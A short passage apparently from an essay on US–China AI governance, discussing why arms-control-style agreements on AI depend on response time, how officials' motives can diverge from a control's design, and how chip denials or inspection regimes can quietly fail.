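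Such an offer might have to come soon. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that an agreement holds only while each country would still have time to respond after discovering that the other had secretly moved ahead. As that time shrinks, even sincere governments have less reason to sign.

### When the design misleads

A control can have every feature in the safety column and still come from bad motives. An American official who wanted to humiliate China might accept equal limits and outside inspection because Congress would not approve anything less. The limits would still protect people in both countries while they lasted. The official's motive would matter more when an inspector reported a violation by an American company and someone had to decide whether to act on it.

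A control can also fail when the officials behind it sincerely want only to prevent a catastrophe. They may deny chips to Chinese developers, who then learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer chips. Or they may sign an agreement whose inspectors miss a secret data centre. The answers in the table would not reveal either failure. Detecting one would require measuring what the developers can build, how well they test it, and how both have changed since the control began.
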